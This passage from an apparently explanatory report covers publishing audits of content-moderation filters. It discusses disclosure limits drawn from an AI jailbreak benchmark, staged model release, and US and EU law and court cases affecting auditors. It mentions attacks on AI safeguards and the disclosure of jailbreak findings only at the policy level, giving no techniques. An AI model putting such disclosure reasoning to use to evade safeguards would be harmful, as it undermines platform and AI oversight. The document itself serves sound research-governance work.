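*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which deals with attacks on AI models' safeguards, usefully distinguishes information that only documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. It suggests that public reports can include overall results, system versions, broad categories, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitised examples. Any decision to publish more should take into account how severe the weakness is, how easily people could exploit it at scale, and whether anyone can patch it.

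If auditors publish only rates, outsiders cannot check the labels behind them. Hartmann and colleagues had to read individual messages from their audit to discover that some of the supposed misses were not hateful. A platform could also dismiss a damaging rate as the product of bad labels, and outsiders would be unable to settle the dispute.

Categories of failures let engineers and other auditors build a comparable test, but more precise categories are more useful to abusers. "Implicit hate" describes a broad problem. A more specific category shows abusers how to evade moderation if a reader could use its description alone to write a message that gets through. An auditor can check for this before publication by asking a colleague who has not seen the data to write such a message from the description.

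*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a study of coded language, uses gated access. The team does not publish its full datasets, prompts or code, but shares them with validated researchers who have a documented safety, governance or harm-reduction purpose and agree to handle the data properly. This still allows most replication, but the original researchers decide who qualifies. They may be slow to approve a critic, and a journalist or small campaign group may have no institution to vouch for them. An independent archive could make those decisions more fairly, but it would need funding.

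Delaying release has a mixed record. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. The makers of Grover, a model designed to imitate fake news, at first gave its larger version only to researchers who emailed them, then made it public several months later. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. The students showed that skilled people could get around the delay. Less skilled people still had to wait until the students released their version.

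Before withholding material, auditors should therefore check whether outsiders could easily rebuild it. In the Twitch audit, most of the test messages came from public datasets, so restricting access to them would have achieved little. The sensitive part was the filter's verdict on each message. An auditor in that position could publish the messages and their labels, so that others can check the test set, and give the individual verdicts only to the platform and approved researchers. The auditor could then release the verdicts once a re-test shows that the missed messages and new ones like them no longer get through. By then the old verdicts would be of little use to an abuser, but other researchers could still use them to check the audit's calculations.

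## Laws, court cases and pressure on researchers

In the United States, free-speech law protects publishing an audit's results much more strongly than it protects the fake accounts and automated collection that may have produced them. European Union law gives researchers a right to some platform data, but not a right to post test messages. Neither US nor EU law requires auditors to tell a platform about findings before publication, though both affect when doing so is wise.

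### What Sandvig v. Barr decided

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms of service counted as unauthorised access, many audits would be crimes. In June 2016, four researchers and a journalism organisation challenged the law on free-speech grounds. The first-named plaintiff, Christian Sandvig, had helped to propose auditing internet platforms two years earlier.

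The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* on 27 March 2020. By then, the only claim left was from Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University. They wanted to test whether hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seeker profiles and job advertisements, each labelled as not real, and compare the rankings. The sites' terms prohibited false information.

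The court concluded that this plan would not be a crime. It divided the internet into public areas and areas behind an "authentication gate", such as a password that shows a visitor is the person entitled to enter. It ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime, though bypassing a gate can be. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass a gate, because they would log in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves and pay any fees.

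Judge John Bates gave several reasons for reading the law narrowly. Terms of service are long, change often and are mostly unread, so they give people poor warning of what might send them to prison. If breaking them were a crime, each website owner could in effect write criminal law. Courts also resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and a broader reading would have forced him to decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

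The researchers' lawyers list the case as a "Victory!" in the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016), and the researchers did get the assurance they needed. But the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether there is a constitutional right to audit, so a court that read the CFAA more broadly would have to consider the free-speech argument afresh.

### What the ruling leaves open

The decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out, but later developments have strengthened it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly, though it left open whether a written policy alone could ever limit access. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough by itself to justify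 charges, though a later administration can withdraw that policy.

None of this prevents a platform from suing for breach of contract. Bates wrote that breaking terms of service "may have consequences for civil liability". The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the CFAA, but in 2022 it lost to LinkedIn on breach of contract and accepted a judgment of $500,000. An academic auditor has no competing business and may cause a platform little measurable loss, but if sued would still have to pay for a defence.

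The ruling does not stop a platform from banning auditors either. It concerns what the government may punish, and the researchers never asked the court to make LinkedIn keep their accounts open.

Auditors sometimes rely on *Sandvig* for more than it decided. The team that tested Twitch's chat filter cited it to defend posting hate speech in violation of the site's terms. The case does support the view that breaking those terms was not in itself a federal crime. But Wilson and Mislove planned to post clearly marked fictional profiles, not abuse, and the judge did not consider someone who opens new accounts after repeated bans. He quoted an appeals court's statement that a person can violate the CFAA when a site has explicitly revoked permission. *Sandvig* does not settle whether an automated ban counts as explicitly revoking permission. It may not, especially on a site where anyone can register.

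The judge also left open whether a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, withdraws permission to visit pages that anyone else can read. If an auditor gives a platform advance notice and its lawyers reply with such a letter, any later test carries more legal risk than the first. An auditor should therefore finish the main test and save the evidence before giving notice, and take legal advice before re-testing if the platform objects.

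### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them, along with information about why each ad was targeted at them. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop and delete their data. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to Facebook's research tools.

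Facebook said that the extension collected data without permission and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to act. Two days after the bans, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook never sued the researchers. Its demand led others to form the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

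Facebook objected to how the Ad Observatory collected data, so withholding the findings would not have protected the project. A project that collects data continuously is more exposed to pressure than a finished test. The researchers depended on Facebook accounts for other work, so the company could hurt them without going to court. An auditor in this position should keep test accounts separate from personal ones and store a copy of the evidence where the platform cannot reach it.

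### Facebook and AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, used a similar method to study Instagram, which Facebook owns. From 2020, volunteers shared what appeared in their feeds. The group reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures of people showing bare skin, a finding Facebook disputed. In May 2021, Facebook raised concerns about data protection and told the group that the project broke its terms. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It ended the project in July and deleted the data, then made the dispute public in August. Facebook denied threatening legal action.

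No court ruled on whether the project was lawful. The group gave up because it could not risk a long case against such a large company. Before contacting a platform, a small organisation should therefore find out who would defend it and whether its insurance covers legal costs. It can also send the platform its results and methods without handing over volunteers' data, which it may have no right to share.

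### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) on 31 July 2023, a month before CCDH collected the 300 posts for its test of X's reporting tools. The lawsuit concerned earlier reports. X claimed that CCDH had scraped the site in breach of its terms and used another organisation's login to reach data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X blamed the resulting publicity for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

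A federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. He concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. X wanted compensation for how advertisers reacted to CCDH's reports, but it had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. Breyer dismissed the contract claim over scraping largely for this reason. X appealed.

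The decision makes it harder for a platform to use its terms of service to recover losses from bad publicity, but it does not give auditors permission to scrape. Breyer applied a California law that allows early dismissal of lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues, and many other places have weaker laws or none. A borrowed login is riskier than a newly created account, because a password is the kind of restriction that the court in *Sandvig* treated as a real barrier.

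Advance notice would probably not have prevented the lawsuit, since X objected to the publicity and to the way CCDH obtained its data. It could have given X a chance to correct the figures and left CCDH with a record of the offer. Such a record is useful if a platform later accuses an auditor of carelessness, but it does not excuse a breach of the platform's terms of service.

### Unequal power

Companies lose little by prohibiting research in their terms of service. They can write a ban in one sentence, but an exception requires someone to define research, check applicants and answer for mistakes. TikTok's terms allowed non-commercial scraping of content in 2021, but by the end of 2022 they prohibited automated extraction for any purpose.

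Companies do not always object to scraping that their terms ban. A representative of one large platform contacted researchers who had scraped it, expressed interest in their findings and said the company did not mind. The company kept the ban so that it could use it against competitors. Another platform gave a researcher permission to collect data automatically and at first agreed to confirm this for a journal, but its legal department then advised against putting anything in writing. An auditor who gives notice may get a friendly reply from a safety team that has no power to waive the terms. Only written permission from someone authorised to give it offers much legal protection.

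Universities have similar incentives. Their lawyers risk little by refusing approval, and their ethics boards often reply that the question is outside their remit. If a researcher goes ahead without formal approval, the university may not help when a company complains. Complaints can also go straight to the university instead of to court, as when the owner of Chain-FS complained about the researchers who had found flaws in its file store.

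The danger is greatest for researchers on short contracts. A tenured professor can usually expect help from the university's lawyers and will keep a salary during a dispute, while a doctoral student may need the next contract to stay in the country. Sandvig suggested in a 2021 lecture that tenured researchers should therefore take on the risky audits. That would protect junior colleagues, but tenured staff are less diverse. If they choose most of the targets, audits may cover fewer filters in the languages and communities they know least about. A department could reduce this problem by letting junior researchers design an audit while a senior colleague opens the accounts and signs the letter to the platform.

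Sandvig also argued for a general right to audit, partly because companies lose so little when audited. A landlord who shows a flat to testers posing as a couple loses part of a day, but a large platform may never notice an audit. This argument works well for tests of automated filters, but less well for tests that send real hate speech to human reviewers.

### Access to data under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to provide data. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. It gives researchers two ways to get data.

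| | Public data | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation who meet further conditions |
| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
| What they can get | Data that is publicly accessible on the platform, in real time where technically possible | Non-public data as well, which can include records of moderation decisions |
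| Duty to publish free of charge | None in Article 40 | Yes, within a reasonable period after the research ends |
| Platform's right to approve the publication | None | None |

On both routes, the research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. Vetted researchers may also study whether a platform's measures against those risks work. Applicants must disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data.

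Detailed rules for vetted access came into force on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which sends the platform a reasoned request if it approves the application. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

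A platform can therefore influence what researchers see but cannot veto their conclusions. Article 40 does not require researchers to send the platform a draft, so an auditor who wants it to correct errors or repair a filter still has to arrange that separately. The duty to publish within a reasonable period could allow 90 days for a repair, but it would be hard to reconcile with an agreement to stay silent until the platform was satisfied.

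Vetted access could give auditors the random samples they cannot draw from outside the platform. To estimate recall, they would need posts the filter left alone as well as those it removed, and they would have to justify access to that larger and more private dataset.

Article 40 doesn't authorise researchers to create test accounts, submit prohibited advertisements or send messages to a filter. It also may not cover many of the systems auditors want to test. Twitch, for example, was not among the platforms the Commission first designated in April 2023. A company that sells a moderation service to websites may fall outside Article 40 because it returns scores to a customer and does not publish users' posts. A separate product isn't covered just because it belongs to the same corporate group as a designated platform. Researchers could ask a designated platform that buys such a service for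 its stored scores and decisions, but the platform may not have access to the supplier's model or training data.

The Commission has enforced the public-data route against X, fining the company €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaking several transparency rules. It found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, including by prohibiting scraping in its terms. In October 2025, the Commission had reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made such access too burdensome. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision. The decision on X supports the view that a platform's terms alone cannot cancel qualifying auditors' access under Article 40.

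### The British power to create a scheme

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. The power covers services regulated under the Online Safety Act, so it could reach smaller platforms than Article 40 does.

The Act itself does not give researchers a right to data. Regulations must specify who qualifies, what services must provide and how requests are enforced. In July 2025, Ofcom set out three ways to improve access: clarifying the existing legal rules, creating new duties backed by a regulator, or using an independent intermediary to manage access. An intermediary could be particularly useful for moderation audits, because it could check a researcher's identity without telling the platform which accounts the researcher was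 using.

A British auditor cannot rely on the Act in a letter to a platform unless regulations covering that service are in force. The Act also concerns the supply of information, so it would not excuse an auditor who broke a platform's terms while testing it with fake accounts.

### Visa restrictions in the United States

The fine on X contributed to another kind of pressure on researchers, US visa restrictions. On 28 May 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced restrictions on foreign officials he held responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. The underlying memo also covered foreign nationals "complicit in" censorship and their immediate families. In December, a State Department cable told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use, had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or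 trust and safety.

After the EU fined X, Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European Commissioner who had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, of penalties under European law. The others were Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse. Rubio accused them of leading efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor" views they opposed.

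In court, the government said the policy was aimed at noncitizens who help foreign governments censor Americans and US technology companies, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). That description fits Breton, who had held public office and threatened penalties. It fits Ahmed less well, because the government named him for publishing research and urging platforms and advertisers to act on it, which an auditor could do without involving any government.

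The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Some of its noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and the coalition had suspended its in-person events in the United States. On 14 July, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment by burdening research and advocacy because of their viewpoint.

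The suspension applies to all visa applicants and holders who work or have worked in the affected fields, not just the coalition's members, according to Fragomen, an immigration law firm. Under the suspension, officials can still review the social media of most temporary visa applicants.

Boasberg did not decide whether any individual visa refusal or deportation was lawful, and he left room for the government to act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. He also declined to issue a special order against retaliation because the remaining threat was too uncertain. On 4 November, the court granted the coalition's request to clarify that the suspension also covers another disputed paragraph. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a case page by the coalition's lawyers, lists filings up to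 that date and shows no appeal.

Ahmed, a US permanent resident, had brought his own case in New York. On 8 September, Judge Loretta Preska dismissed it because a recent appeals ruling left her without jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", and kept an order against his detention in force for five business days so that he could appeal. In *We will not be silenced* (2026), his organisation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the threatened deportation as a response to his work on online safety.

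These cases show that noncitizens in the United States may put their immigration status at risk by publishing an audit. Sending findings only to the platform would not remove that risk, because the government also objected to pressure on platforms. An audit team can let each member decide whether to appear as an author or spokesperson, and should not press anyone whose visa is at stake. The team should also avoid publishing the names or emails of trust-and-safety employees who receive a report. This could harm those on H-1B visas, because they did the kind of work listed in the cable.

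### Safe harbours for research

A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow stated conditions will not face certain legal claims or penalties. In August 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add a safe harbour to its terms to protect journalists and researchers who collect data automatically or use temporary research accounts. Facebook did not adopt the proposal, and two years later it demanded that the Ad Observatory shut down.

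US senators proposed to impose such protection by law in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which they released in draft in December 2021. The draft would have blocked both civil claims and criminal charges over data collection for journalism or research, provided that the project:

- aimed to inform the public about a matter of public concern;
- took reasonable measures to protect users' privacy;
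- took reasonable measures to avoid misleading users through its research accounts;
- did not materially burden the platform's technical operation.

Congress did not pass the bill. It would have helped the Ad Observatory more than the Twitch team because it protected the collection of information. A court might have accepted that sending messages to a filter and recording the results counted as collection, but the draft did not clearly permit auditors to post hate speech. A closed test with no users present would at least have met the condition about misleading users.

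The draft's main conditions did not include advance notice. Such notice is common in computer security, where companies often promise not to sue researchers who follow coordinated disclosure. In 2024, Longpre and others proposed a similar arrangement for testing AI models. Companies would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if the researchers complied with disclosure rules.

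If such a condition were applied unchanged to moderation, it could spoil a test by requiring auditors to notify the platform beforehand, or delay publication indefinitely by requiring the platform to fix the problem first. A workable condition would require notice after the test and before publication, with a fixed date and an exception for urgent threats to users. It should also let auditors keep their legal protection if they withhold details that would help abusers.

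The privacy objection to safe harbours has a serious precedent. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge, collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the quiz. Data collected with good intentions can also be stolen. Defenders of safe harbours reply that the protection would depend on secure storage and limited use, so a researcher who sold the data would lose the protection. But that punishes the researcher only after people have lost their privacy. For a moderation audit, collecting less data is a better safeguard. A test that uses the auditor's own messages may need no personal data from users.

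The security objection to protecting researchers from suspension is that fraudsters would claim to be researchers. A platform that sees thousands of automated messages cannot tell who sent them, and it would be unreasonable to make it find out before blocking them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent institutions could help decide which researchers deserve protection. For moderation audits, such an institution could hold a confidential list of test accounts and confirm an account's purpose only after the platform had banned it. The platform could then restore the account without having known about the test in advance. But it would now know that the account belonged to the auditor, so the auditor would have to send the remaining messages from other accounts.
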